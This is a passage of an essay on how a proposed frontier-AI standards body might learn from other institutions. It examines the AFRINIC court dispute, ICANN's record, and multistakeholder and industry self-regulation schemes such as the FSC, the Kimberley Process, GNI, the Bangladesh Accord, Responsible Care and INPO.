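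Cloud Innovation took AFRINIC to court. NANOG's *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, reports that in the first case a judge granted an injunction on 29 March, the injunction was overturned at another hearing on 7 July, and Cloud Innovation's appeal failed. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* had reached number 30 by the end of 2021, though other parties brought some of the cases, and one entry records a new injunction for Cloud Innovation. In an update to members, AFRINIC said that the litigation had cost millions of dollars and that Cloud Innovation had also tried to freeze AFRINIC's bank accounts.

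#### How AFRINIC lost control of itself

From 2022, AFRINIC's board had too few directors to make decisions. In March 2023 Cloud Innovation, the member that AFRINIC had tried to discipline, asked the Supreme Court of Mauritius to appoint a receiver, an official who manages a company on a court's behalf. The court did so that September, but an appeal delayed matters until October 2024. A new receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, took over in February 2025 to organise an election for all eight elected seats on the board.

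The election had problems from the start. The committee that vetted candidates had no member from Africa. The Mauritian company register also turned out to list Cloud Innovation as a full company member, a status none of the other 2,000 or so address holders had. This status can matter more than a vote, because company law gives registered members a say in appointing directors.

On 18 June 2025, ICANN asked the Supreme Court of Mauritius to order a new committee and a public clarification of Cloud Innovation's status. The judge dismissed the application the next day. According to a statement on behalf of the registry and its receiver (AFRINIC, 2025), she held that ICANN had no standing and was not acting reasonably in insisting on a new committee. In the statement, the registry and its receiver promised to provide the clarification voluntarily. *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved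 AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (Internet Governance Project, 2025) reports that the court rejected a parallel challenge from TISPA, an association of internet providers, on the same day.

Voting in person took place on 23 June. AFRINIC's bylaws let a member carry no more than five proxies, but the receiver's rules also allowed unlimited powers of attorney. In *Concerning Allegations Regarding AFRINIC's Board of Directors' Election* (2025), ICANN's president, Kurt Erik Lindqvist, wrote that ICANN had heard that people arrived with large numbers of these documents, and that some members found on coming to vote that someone else claimed to represent them. He also asked whether a lobbying group called the Number Resource Society had obtained the list of voters. The organisers suspended the election that afternoon, and the receiver later annulled it. The court gave the receiver until 30 September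 to hold another, according to the South African internet providers' association (ISPA, 2025).

#### What ICANN could do

ICANN had very little power over any of this. Lindqvist's letter contained fourteen questions, with answers due the following day. The receiver answered them, but in so little detail that ICANN wrote again in July. In *ICANN’s Open Letter to the Mauritius Minister of Information Technology*, also addressed to the receiver, Lindqvist (2025) suggested an independent election expert, public declarations of interest from candidates, and staggered terms for directors. He said these were ideas, not a directive. Lindqvist (2026) states in *Request for Clarification Regarding Reported April 2025 Smart Africa Meeting on AFRINIC* that ICANN endorsed no candidates in either 2025 election and declined an invitation to observe a meeting about AFRINIC in April of that year.

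The strongest step open to ICANN was a compliance review. ICANN recognises the regional registries under a set of criteria called ICP-2, which include independence and equal treatment of members, and Lindqvist warned twice that AFRINIC might be failing them. But a registry that fails a review is hard to punish. When ICANN removes a registrar, the customers move to a competitor, but AFRINIC has no competitor in its region, so a penalty would fall on the operators already suffering from the crisis. Lindqvist's repeated questions about backups suggest that ICANN was not sure anyone else could take over the records.

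In July 2025 Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind AFRINIC up. AFRINIC told its members in a *Communiqué* (2025) that Cloud Innovation wanted to choose the liquidator. Cloud Innovation argued that liquidation, with a court-supervised handover, was the only way to protect the networks that depend on the registry. Lindqvist called the request an attempt by one member to gain control for commercial reasons. The prime minister of Mauritius responded by having AFRINIC made a "declared company", a special status under the country's company law.

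#### How things stand in late 2026

AFRINIC has a working board again. Members elected it in September 2025 with what AFRINIC describes as record turnout, and the receiver has continued to approve new addresses. ITWeb's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (2026) reports that members discussed policy there in November 2026. But Cloud Innovation has asked the court to invalidate the directors' appointment, opposed the receiver's request to step down, and objected to any change in the bylaws. The receiver was still in place in late October.

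AFRINIC (2026) announced that on 14 May the court let ICANN join the main case, the winding-up proceedings, as a party. The same day, the court issued an interim order against Cloud Innovation over a claim by an affiliated company, Larus, that the court had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. Vitus reports that the court later revived the winding-up petition, although AFRINIC and ICANN objected, after Cloud Innovation's lawyer explained why he had missed a hearing. An unnamed judge said to expect the case in February 2027, but Vitus found no published order with that date.

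The company register is in dispute again. In CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa's Internet Resources?*, Vitus reported that Cloud Innovation was back on a copy dated 28 October 2026. The next day the receiver demanded that the registrar of companies remove it. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, sets out both sides. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 that, in the version it has published, directs the registrar to add it as a member. AFRINIC cited the same order that month as evidence that the receiver was correcting the mistake, but it now points to an oral ruling of 19 June 2025, the day ICANN lost its application. In that ruling, the court described Cloud Innovation as simply a "resource member", the ordinary category for address holders.

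AFRINIC's experience is a warning about litigation more than about voting rules. Cloud Innovation, a member with valuable assets to protect, kept AFRINIC in court for over five years, and AFRINIC paid its lawyers out of the other members' fees. SAFA's members would be far richer than Cloud Innovation. If SAFA tried to expel one, it would need money set aside for the lawsuit, a board that a court could not easily leave without a quorum, and a plan for someone else to take over SAFA's work.

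### Who takes part

*The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, an article by Lu Heng on CircleID, gives participation figures for ICANN and two regional internet registries. Lu has an obvious interest in discrediting the registries, so the figures deserve more weight than his conclusions. ICANN's 85th public meeting had 2,195 participants, of whom 1,517 came in person, and an average session had 47 people in the room. The two registries are sister organizations of AFRINIC and are separate from ICANN. APNIC, which serves the Asia-Pacific region, had 451 people in the room and 60 online at a recent meeting, where three policy proposals reached consensus. At RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, 1,039 of 19,713 eligible members voted in May 2025, a turnout of 5.3 percent.

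Lu argues that being affected by a decision is different from having authorised it. In his view, 47 people in a room have no mandate to bind network operators, who bear the consequences if a policy is wrong. He would limit the registries to keeping accurate records and leave leasing and prices to the market. This would also leave Cloud Innovation free to lease out its addresses. Pari Esfandiari, in a comment on the article, agrees that attendance does not make a body legitimate, but thinks fair procedures, transparency and accountability can.

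Low turnout makes it easier for a small group to win an election, which is a more immediate danger than a weak mandate. At RIPE NCC's turnout, 520 votes, or about 2.6 percent of the membership, would have been a majority. A group that collected a few hundred powers of attorney could win such an election, which is why AFRINIC's lack of a limit on them mattered so much. A body for frontier AI would have too few members for this tactic to work, but it might hold open votes for researchers or civil-society groups, and those could be packed with supporters, as steel companies showed at the National Electrical Code's annual meeting.

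Attendance figures also leave out who chairs the working groups and who writes the drafts, and they don't measure influence. More people commented on the .org contract than attended ICANN's 85th meeting, but the contract did not change.

### What ICANN has done well

Despite these failures, the domain name system works. A web address leads to the same place in Nairobi, Beijing and São Paulo, and no rival root has attracted a substantial share of users. ICANN does not deserve all the credit, since everyone has an incentive to keep the root from splitting. But it has added more than a thousand top-level domains since 2013 without breaking the system.

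ICANN also survived the end of US government stewardship. Four US states sued to stop the transition in 2016, and opponents in Congress predicted that authoritarian governments would take over. A federal judge refused to block the transition, and ten years later governments still have only an advisory role. In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's national domains from the root. ICANN refused within days, saying that it had to stay neutral and that its mission did not include punishing countries. A body controlled by one government or a group of allies might well have agreed.

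### Does the record show capture?

In early 2026 Chris McElroy, a veteran of several internet governance groups, asked about twenty questions in the CircleID article *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. They included whether "multi-stakeholder" was a buzzword for corporate or state capture, and what people governing AI could learn if ICANN's accountability had been "mostly performative". He admitted some bias from his own experience with ICANN.

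In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Stanford research scholar Charles Mok answered that internet governance is imperfect but largely works. He rejected the word "performative" without arguing the point at length. Mok is a trustee of the Internet Society and serves on ICANN's Nominating Committee, so he too has a stake in the system.

Bekele replied that the public record of panel cases proves him wrong. By her account, companies have brought more than a dozen cases since 2012, spending millions of dollars on legal fees, and even the winners rarely got a useful remedy. Besides .africa and Namecheap, she cites Dot Registry, which applied for .inc, .llc and .llp and won its case and $235,000 in costs, but did not get the domains. Bekele is a losing applicant describing her own dispute, and her article leaves out the rule on government support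 that her application failed to meet.

Her argument about remedies still holds up. The panels in the .africa, .org and .web cases each found a breach, and each left the next step to ICANN. This makes sense if the aim is to keep arbitrators from running the domain name system, but it lets a board lose a case and still reach the result it wanted, provided it follows the correct procedure the second time. Capture by any one group is harder to establish. The companies that fund ICANN gained from the .org contract, governments gained from .africa, and neither group got its way over .xxx or the sale of .org. ICANN seems to give in to whoever presses it hardest, unless a panel or a public official presses back.

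Mok and Bekele both now think that AI needs something different from ICANN, though their exchange suggests a wider disagreement. In a comment under Bekele's article, Mok said that he had never proposed ICANN as a model for AI, because its mandate does not cover content or data. Bekele replied with one of Mok's posts from July 2024, which called ICANN a "potential model". Mok's main complaint is that civil society had a place in ICANN from the beginning and has almost none in AI governance. Mok (2026) adds in *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* that ICANN arose when most governments hardly knew what the internet was and today's big technology companies were small or did not exist. Governments now see AI as a matter of national security and industrial competition, so they are unlikely to hand it over in the same way.

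Mark Datysgeld, commenting on McElroy's article, pointed out that everyone's need for the root gives ICANN its power and also makes it worth capturing. Like Mueller, he sees no equivalent in AI. His reason is that anyone can copy an open-weight model, retrain it and run it without asking permission. He thinks capture will be a danger only where something else becomes hard to avoid, such as chip supply, the large distribution platforms or legal compliance rules, and he doubts that any of these will be constraining enough. His doubt is more convincing for existing models than for new frontier models, which nobody can train without a lot of computing power.

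## What does the record of other multistakeholder bodies show?

Most multistakeholder bodies have no power comparable to ICANN's control over the DNS root. They can offer a company only a label, a certificate or the reputation that comes with membership. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began as a project at Harvard Law School in 2010, assessed 40 such bodies in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). After ten years of research, it concluded that they do not reliably protect people from abuses by companies.

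### A study of forty initiatives

The 40 initiatives all set international standards that affect human rights, and more than 10,000 companies take part in them. They cover products such as coffee, palm oil, toys and clothing. Two-thirds work in farming, forestry, fishing, mining or energy. Only one is specific to technology and none to finance or health care, so the sample mostly covers industries unlike AI.

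According to MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose Press Kit FAQ*, researchers interviewed hundreds of people, from staff to the workers the initiatives were supposed to protect, read more than 1,500 pages of procedures, and sat in on meetings. MSI Integrity invited all 40 initiatives to check its data, and 21 responded, according to its *Not Fit-For-Purpose Datasets*.

Nearly all the initiatives that disclose who governs them have both companies and civil-society groups on their main decision-making body. Only 13 percent include the people whom the standards are meant to help, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine, and none gives them a majority. Charities usually sit in their place. A charity that wants a stricter rule has to win over some of the companies, and a company that dislikes the rule can ask for another round of consultation. The charity may run out of money for staff while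 the company is still raising objections.

Monitoring was weak too. MSI Integrity compared the ten oldest initiatives with the ten newest and found none whose procedures addressed all the difficulties workers face in reporting abuse, including reprisals and inspectors who don't speak the local language. Most initiatives did not require unannounced audits. In the worst example, a garment factory in Pakistan received a certificate under the standard of Social Accountability International, one of the 40 initiatives, three weeks before a fire there killed nearly 300 workers.

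Someone harmed by a member company had little chance of redress. Only 27 of the initiatives had a complaints procedure, seven of those disclosed specific outcomes, and three required the victim's input on the remedy. The standards could also be narrower than the names implied. More than three-quarters of the initiatives used words such as "fair" or "sustainable" in their name or mission, but of eight prominent ones that cover supply chains, only one required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed date. An AI certificate that covered only biological weapons and hacking could similarly mislead buyers into thinking a model was safe in general.

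### Is the verdict fair?

Bennett Freeman, a co-founder of one of the 40 initiatives, called the verdict premature in *Rethinking MSIs*, a blog series from the International Human Rights Clinic. He argued that the initiatives differ too much for generalisations, and that their founders meant them to supplement governments, not replace them. He also pointed out that it is hard to show that an abuse would have happened without an initiative. In its *Response to MSI Integrity report*, ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, objects that the study underplays the differences between initiatives and notes that a public library holds more than 700 studies of the standards' effects. Both critics have an interest in the model, but they accept many of the study's findings and agree that voluntary standards cannot replace regulation.

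The study relies largely on written procedures. These are good evidence that monitoring was weak, because a body that never makes unannounced visits will miss things. They are poorer evidence that conditions did not improve, since judging that requires a comparison with similar factories or forests outside the scheme.

Evidensia's *Driving decent work in supply chains* summarises a later systematic review of 41 studies that make this comparison, covering voluntary schemes in farming and clothing. About a third of the reported effects were positive and statistically significant. The researchers could not distinguish 55 percent of the effects in farming, and 63 percent in clothing, from chance. The results for wages were worse, and 24 percent of the wage effects in farming were negative. ISEAL and the Rainforest Alliance, which certifies farms, were partners in the review, so bias in favour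 of certification is unlikely to explain such modest results.

*Global governance through voluntary sustainability standards* (Marx, Depoorter and colleagues, 2024) draws on a wider literature and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds many cases of improvement, but no sector, region or scheme that had consistently met its aims. Success on one measure did not guarantee success on another. One study of coffee farms in Uganda and Ethiopia found that Rainforest Alliance certification reduced child labour, but boys spent no more time at school and girls spent slightly less.

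*Questioning Impact* (Jellema, Werner and colleagues, 2022) criticizes most research for looking for a direct effect on a single group, such as farmers or local communities. Such research can miss what happens elsewhere. For example, after palm oil certification spread in Indonesia, illegal deforestation by uncertified producers fell, but their legal deforestation accelerated.

These averages combine very different institutions, so they can't show which design features matter. It helps to look more closely at four bodies, each with one distinctive feature.

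### The Forest Stewardship Council: equal votes

Environmental groups, timber companies and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty. It certifies forests and lets companies put its tree logo on wood and paper from them. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Each chamber splits its votes equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones.

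A motion at the FSC's general assembly needs a majority in every chamber. This is close to the rule Mueller and Yoo recommend, and it stops timber companies from outvoting environmentalists. It also lets the companies block any stricter rules, so it protects the existing standard.

Greenpeace International, a founding member, left the FSC in March 2018 despite its system of equal votes. According to an Associated Press story republished by Working Forest, Greenpeace thought the FSC had succeeded in some regions but was failing where corruption was high and civil society weak. Greenpeace International (2018) wanted certification schemes to publish their assessment reports and maps of the areas where wood was cut, so that outsiders could check them. It still encouraged companies that needed new wood to buy fully FSC-certified timber and do extra checks of their own. FSC (2018) replied that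 Greenpeace's national offices could decide for themselves whether to stay, and that those in Canada, the United States and New Zealand, among others, remained members.

Other early supporters were harsher about the chambers. In a letter published by Earthsight, an investigative group, they complained that the timber industry was drowning out the environmental chamber, which usually led to weaker standards. The letter comes from one side of the dispute, but there is independent evidence that industry has outsized influence. *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* analyses 7,945 public comments on eight standards between 2012 and 2019. Industry groups submitted a disproportionate share of them, and standard-setters were more likely to adopt comments that weakened a standard than comments that strengthened it. This does not prove capture, since some weakening comments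 may have corrected impractical rules, but it does suggest that seat counts, like attendance figures for ICANN's meetings, are a poor guide to influence.

The FSC sanctions companies by withdrawing their certificates and the right to use its logo. Fox News' *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* gives the example of Korindo, a Korean-Indonesian company that held FSC certificates while it was clearing rainforest. An environmental group filed a complaint in 2017. The FSC investigated and negotiated over remedies, and ended its association with Korindo only in 2021, after the two could not agree on how outsiders would verify the company's progress. Korindo lost the logo but could still sell timber and palm oil to buyers who did not ask for FSC certification.

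Three studies cited by Marx and colleagues test whether FSC certification changes what happens in forests.

- In Mexico, Blackman and colleagues (2018) compared certified forests with similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. They found no significant effect on deforestation.
- In Chile, Heilmayr and Lambin (2016) used the same type of comparison for landowners who had joined the FSC or two other private schemes. FSC certification slowed the conversion of native forest to plantations. Across the three, schemes with closer collaboration between environmental groups and industry did better.
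- In Gabon and the Republic of Congo, Zwerts and colleagues (2024) set up camera traps in 14 logging concessions, half of them certified. The certified forests had more mammals, especially large ones. The cameras recorded no earlier period, however, so careful companies may simply have been likelier to seek certification.

### The Kimberley Process: a veto for every government

In the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars with diamonds. The Kimberley Process, which began work in 2003, is supposed to keep such stones off the market. More than 75 countries take part. They apply it through national laws and import and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Has Kimberly Process Lost Its Sparkle?* An exporting government seals each parcel of rough diamonds and issues a certificate, and the importing country refuses parcels that lack one. Participants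 may trade rough diamonds only with each other.

This gives the Kimberley Process a much stronger sanction than the FSC's, because a country it excludes loses access to almost the whole legal diamond market. In 2004 the Process removed the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and readmitted it three years later.

Only governments vote in the Kimberley Process, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Diamond companies and charities take part as observers. This makes it closer to an intergovernmental body than to the multistakeholder scheme it is reputed to be. It also defines conflict diamonds narrowly, as stones that rebel movements sell to fund wars against legitimate governments, so diamonds linked to violence by a government's own forces do not count.

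Zimbabwe exposed both weaknesses. Its army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global Witness leaves Kimberley Process*. Kimberley Process participants restricted exports from the fields for a time and argued over whether to let them resume. In June 2011, charities walked out of a meeting in Kinshasa over the scheme's failure to address human rights abuses (Global Witness, 2011). Later that year, the scheme authorised exports by two companies at Marange.

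Global Witness, which had helped create the scheme, left in December. Ford (2011) reports that the group also blamed the Kimberley Process for failing to stop conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and for tolerating open breaches by Venezuela. The problem returned in 2022, when participants could not even agree to discuss whether diamonds from Russia, the largest producer, were helping to pay for the invasion of Ukraine. The European Union and the other members of the G7 later imposed their own bans.

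Supporters credit the Kimberley Process with sharply reducing the trade in conflict diamonds. Its contribution is hard to measure because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the process began.

### The Global Network Initiative: assessments that few people can read

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the only technology body in MSI Integrity's sample. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Yahoo had earlier given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist. Member companies promise to resist government demands for censorship or users' data where they can, and to be open about the demands they receive.

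GNI checks these promises through periodic assessments. A company chooses a GNI-approved assessor to examine its policies and a selection of real cases, such as a government's request for a dissident's emails. GNI's board, which includes companies and outsiders, reads the report and decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles. The public gets only a summary. Companies can withhold material to protect trade secrets or legal advice, or because a law requires secrecy.

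The limits of this system became obvious in June 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed how American intelligence agencies obtained data from large internet companies. The law barred the companies from telling even their fellow members much about it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left GNI that October because it could no longer endorse joint statements that depended on knowing how secure the companies' products were. Three months later, GNI announced that, according to its assessments, all three founders were in compliance.

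Nobody established that the companies had broken GNI's rules over the surveillance. The companies could not disclose enough for anyone to judge, and GNI could not have compelled them to disclose more. If GNI had found a breach, it could have withheld a favourable finding or expelled the company. Either penalty would have embarrassed Google, but few customers would have left.

The same problem would arise with frontier developers, because an assessor might see trade secrets or classified work that a standards body could never share with its civil-society members. SAFA could reduce the problem by publishing test results in full unless they would help someone build a weapon, and by stating what it left out.

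GNI's scope is also narrow, because its principles cover only how companies respond to governments. Freeman, writing for the International Human Rights Clinic, acknowledges a public perception that GNI protects online privacy in general. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook had belonged to GNI for five years, but the scandal lay outside GNI's rules because no government had demanded the data.

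### The Bangladesh Accord: a contract that unions could enforce

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Inspectors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building but had not examined its structure. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that more than 200 companies eventually joined. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair.

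The Accord put pressure on factories and brands in different ways.

1. Each brand listed the factories it bought from and paid a fee based on how much it bought. The Accord used this money to employ its own engineers, so factories did not choose or pay their inspectors.
2. The engineers inspected each factory and published their report and a schedule of repairs.
3. The brands had to make sure that the factory could afford the repairs, for example by paying higher prices or arranging a loan.
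4. A factory that refused to make repairs lost its orders from every brand in the Accord.
5. If a brand broke its own promises, a union could take it to the steering committee and then to arbitration. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

The engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories. By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections by the time the contract expired in 2018, and over 90 percent by mid-2020. A much smaller share of factories had completed every repair. Some of the most expensive work, such as fire alarms and structural reinforcement, took longest.

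In 2016 two global union federations used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to help pay for the work. The arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories. The terms of the arbitration kept the brands' names secret, so even the most enforceable of the four schemes gave powerful members some protection from publicity.

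Local politics was harder to overcome. A factory that had lost its orders went to court in Bangladesh, and in 2018 judges told the Accord to close its office there. After a long negotiation, a new national body took over the inspections in 2020, with factory owners, brands and unions sharing its board. The brands and unions signed a new international agreement in 2021 and extended it to Pakistan in 2023.

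The repair figures are more direct evidence than a certificate, because anyone could look up whether a factory had installed fire doors. They do not show what would have happened without the Accord. Evidensia lists the Accord among the most studied programmes in the clothing industry but gives no separate result for it. The closest comparison is the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which American retailers ran without union seats. It also reported that its factories had completed over 90 percent of repairs.

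### Does enforcement matter more than who has a seat?

A post in the same blog series on MSI Integrity's site argues that cooperation between companies and other groups works only if the agreement is concrete, the implementation transparent and the commitments binding. On this view, the number of groups with seats matters less. The Accord achieved a great deal with two main parties. The FSC carefully balances its three chambers, but it still took four years to act against Korindo.

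The other two cases only partly fit this explanation. The Kimberley Process's rules are binding law in every participating country, and it could shut an offender out of the market, but the governments that would have to impose this penalty include the offender and its allies. GNI has outside assessors, but most outsiders cannot see their findings. The Accord's rules were binding in practice because unions, which had a reason to enforce them, could read the inspection reports and start a case without asking the companies for permission.

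So who has a seat matters if the seat comes with power to act. The systematic review behind Evidensia's summary found that involving established trade unions was central to lasting improvement, and that worker committees created for the purpose were poor substitutes. Similarly, in Chile, closer collaboration with environmental groups was associated with better forest protection. An AI standards body could give a similar role to an organisation with its own members and lawyers, such as a consumer association or a union of the workers affected, and let it bring a case against a developer.

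The Alliance complicates this argument. If the Alliance, a group of retailers without unions, reported as many repairs as the Accord, then money, frequent inspections and the threat of losing orders may explain most of the repairs. But the Alliance operated alongside the Accord in the same industry, after the same disaster, and its members knew the public would compare the two.

In *Fostering compliance with voluntary sustainability standards through institutional design*, Depoorter and Marx (2023) examined 13 farming and forestry standards. They concluded that enforcement appears necessary for such standards to operate, but that schemes combine it with other mechanisms in many ways. They left the question of which mechanisms work best to later research.

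Four hand-picked cases cannot settle it either, because they differ in much besides their rules. An engineer can spot a missing fire door more easily than an outsider can spot a censorship demand that an internet company should have refused. The Accord also dealt with a few hundred buyers in one country, and factory repairs cost them little compared with their sales. Delaying a frontier model might cost its developer far more.

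The companies that accept a binding contract may also be those that would have behaved better than others even without one. Brands signed the Accord while rescuers were still searching the rubble or soon afterwards, when many of them already wanted to act. To separate the effect of the contract from the companies' existing willingness to act, researchers would need to compare similar companies under binding and voluntary rules. That will be difficult in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

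## When has an industry policed itself, and when has it not?

SAFA's founders are all companies, so its closest precedents are bodies that an industry runs for itself. Three American examples have long records. Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety and environmental code, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects reactors on behalf of the companies that run them, and FINRA regulates stockbrokers. Their results differ widely, as do five conditions that may explain why: whether a public regulator oversees the body, what it can do to a member that breaks the rules, whether insurers support it, how much it keeps secret, and whether one member's accident hurts the others.

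### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites figures showing favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company suffered for its competitors' accidents. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they had emerged only in industries that people thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

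The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, which specified what a company should organise without setting the results it should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but a board member described its approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist, and it had not expelled any members by the time King and Lenox wrote.

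Such a code appeals to a company with something to hide. If one manufacturer has modern plants and another has an old plant that leaks solvent, outsiders can learn something from how each responds to complaints when there is no code. Once both have signed one, they look alike, and after an accident the second can tell a court that it followed accepted industry practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". It leads to adverse selection, in which poor performers are the keenest to join, and to moral hazard, in which members make less effort once they are protected. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) adds free riding, since a company can benefit from the industry's better reputation without paying for any of the improvement. The Australian study *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994) had already found such collective-action problems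 in Responsible Care.

Some companies had a better reason to join. DuPont, for example, was so large and so closely associated with chemicals that it stood to gain from improving the industry's reputation even if other companies did nothing.

#### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox tested the code against the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database of the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were big and had about a third of the plants.

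1. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound limit.
2. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of a given size. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions.
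3. They combined the scores of each company's plants, giving more weight to larger plants, and measured the change from one year to the next.
4. They compared members with non-members, allowing for differences in size, public visibility, focus on chemicals and existing pollution.

Members were dirtier than other companies in the same industry, and they improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain, because the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test was weak, however, since it could detect an effect only at companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the code sped up improvement, but weaker reason to think it slowed improvement.

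Another possible explanation is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox also found no sign that polluters rushed to join after 1990, as they might have if the code had become known as a way to hide poor performance. The study did not measure accidents, which had caused the industry's crisis.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the pace picked up after 1990. But members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from companies outside the association. King and Lenox tentatively suggest that campaigners turned their attention to the companies that had not signed the code, which would mean the code affected non-members more than members.

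#### What outside checks changed

The industry replied that the study described an old programme, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association had replaced the codes with a management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. It later required members to have the management system certified by outside auditors. Basta, writing in the chemical trade press, thought compulsory compliance and auditing had put the industry ahead of other manufacturers.

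An outside auditor can catch a company that signed the code and then did nothing, which is the easiest way to cheat. However, a certified management system shows that a plant has procedures for reducing pollution, which it can follow without reducing pollution much. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says that a federal government report credited his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care to fulfil its promise. That credit supports the view that public criticism caused the reform, but it doesn't measure how much the reform reduced emissions. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry's long-term improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

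### The nuclear operators: private ratings and a public regulator

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident happened at one company's plant, but it brought the entire industry under suspicion, and a second accident could have closed reactors across the country. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main account of INPO, takes its title from this shared danger and describes the institute as a surprising success.

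INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work and know what good practice looks like. INPO then rates the plant and keeps the rating confidential, except that the utilities' chief executives see one another's ratings at a private meeting. Criticism from forty people who run reactors themselves is harder for a chief executive to dismiss as ignorant than criticism from a newspaper.

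Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Under a separate arrangement, the operators also share some of the cost of harm to the public.

The industry's self-regulation operates under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at every site and can shut a plant down. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They use Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

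Events at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggest that peer pressure needs this support. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, before the public knew of the problem, but the managers kept their jobs until the regulator acted. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the utility a scathing letter, and the utility's chairman and president both left in 1988.

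Confidentiality helps nuclear plant operators talk more freely about mistakes, because they don't expect to read about them in the press. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withhold reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations from a campaign group, reasoning in part that the industry might otherwise stop sharing them. The public loses less from this secrecy than it would elsewhere, since NRC inspectors can see the plants for themselves.

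#### How much credit does INPO deserve?

Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews and describes safety before Three Mile Island as appalling. Interviews with insiders are a good way to learn how INPO influenced managers, but they can't establish how much of the later safety improvement it caused. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but nobody can make that comparison for INPO because every utility with a reactor belonged to it.

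Several other things changed at the same time. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits new NRC regulations between 1979 and 1985 with helping to make the industry relatively safe. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the public scrutiny that followed the accident and to the protest movements, whose members learned to diagnose the faults of particular plants. Utilities also had a commercial motive, because a reactor earns nothing while it is out of service.

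The NRC's contribution is also in dispute. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who*, by the watchdog group POGO, claims that for nearly twenty years the agency let serious safety problems persist before anyone fixed them, if anyone did. If POGO is right, either INPO contributed more to safety than the formal arrangements suggest, or safety improved less than Rees believed. INPO probably helped, since its inspections found problems and its members had strong reasons to listen, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

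King and Lenox name two more advantages that INPO had over Responsible Care. It had far fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that taught a neighbour to run its reactor better was unlikely to lose customers.

### FINRA: a private regulator that firms have to join

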